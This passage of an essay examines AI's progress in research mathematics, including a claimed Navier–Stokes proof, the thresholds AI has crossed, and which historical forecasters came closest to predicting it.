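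How much the result owes to earlier work is less clear. Diego Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing how a carefully shaped force can make a fluid break down, and the mathematician Charles Fefferman called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster and Alpöge were close to a result of their own after nearly a year of work with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, says that OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough, and that Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained the model on his Codex sessions. OpenAI says his prompts couldn't have influenced the result.

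By October, experts who had read more of the proof doubted that it followed the Spanish approach at all. Gonzalo Cao-Labora, a mathematician, thought the resemblance might be superficial. If he is right, the model relied less on earlier work than OpenAI believed. But that work may still have helped OpenAI decide where to use its computing power, by showing that a breakdown was likely.

### Which thresholds AI has crossed

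AI has passed the test threshold in mathematics, with olympiad gold in 2025 and FrontierMath in 2026. It has also reached the task threshold for proving a given statement when a proof of up to about 12 pages exists, but not the threshold for writing up the work. Referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten October solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

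AI has met the result threshold even if every Millennium claim turns out to be flawed, because mathematicians already credit AI with substantial contributions to some of their preprints. Claude's work on the Riemann proof would also count as a substantial AI contribution, since Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps.

Nothing shows that AI has reached the whole-process threshold. In the September and October releases, people picked the problems and the model solved them. A question that would test the missing part could read:

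> Will a study published by 31 December 2029 report that mathematicians who didn't know who wrote each research question rated AI's questions at least as worth pursuing as those from specialists in the same sub-field? The question is void if no study published by then makes this comparison.

Differences between the sub-fields of mathematics are harder to establish. In June every system failed on a problem in metric geometry, while one system produced a nearly publishable proof about random processes. But that is only one problem from each sub-field, and in October each problem on the list was solved by at least one system. In theory, combinatorics should be among the easiest sub-fields for AI, because a counterexample there is often a small graph that a computer can check in seconds. The random sample of 200 conjectures included only one conjecture from several sub-fields, so it can't be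 used to rank them. The best evidence would be the thousands of problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve, sorted by sub-field.

### Who came closest

| Forecast | Outcome by late November 2026 | Error in timing |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: an important new theorem by 1968 | Arguably 1996, certainly by 2026 | At least 28 years too early |
| Connes: Millennium problems inaccessible to computers | One apparently settled, others claimed | No date, but wrong after 26 years |
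| Christiano and Yudkowsky: under 8% and at least 16% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Both expected it later |
| Litt: no AI papers on a par with the best of 2025 by 2030 | Undecided | Litt expects to have been too slow |
| Tao: thousands of conjectures within a few years | Solutions to hundreds claimed within ten months | About right so far |

Tao came closest, in both his timing and his reasoning. He expected AI to succeed by trying a huge number of problems and solving some, including a few famous ones, and OpenAI's run of 4,000 problems was much like that. He also had the easiest task, because he was forecasting only a few years ahead, after AI had already won olympiad gold. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how surprised he should have been.

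Simon and Newell were right that a machine could find important proofs, but wrong about how and when. They expected progress to come from programs like Logic Theorist, which searched using rules of thumb. The systems that succeeded learned from an enormous amount of human writing and used vastly more computing power than anyone had in 1958. Someone who accepted their argument could not have known that both were needed, and could have repeated the ten-year forecast every decade until the 1990s.

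The outcome of Litt's bet may depend on its conditions about cost and quality. The Navier–Stokes run cost $22 million, enough to pay a mathematician $150,000 a year for almost 150 years, so it would fail the cost condition. Many of the October solutions would probably meet that condition, but Litt may not think they read like the best papers of 2025.

Connes made the boldest claim and appears to have been wrong, though it isn't yet clear why. He underestimated computers if the Navier–Stokes proof turns out to contain a new idea, or overestimated how much originality the problem required if the proof combines existing techniques.
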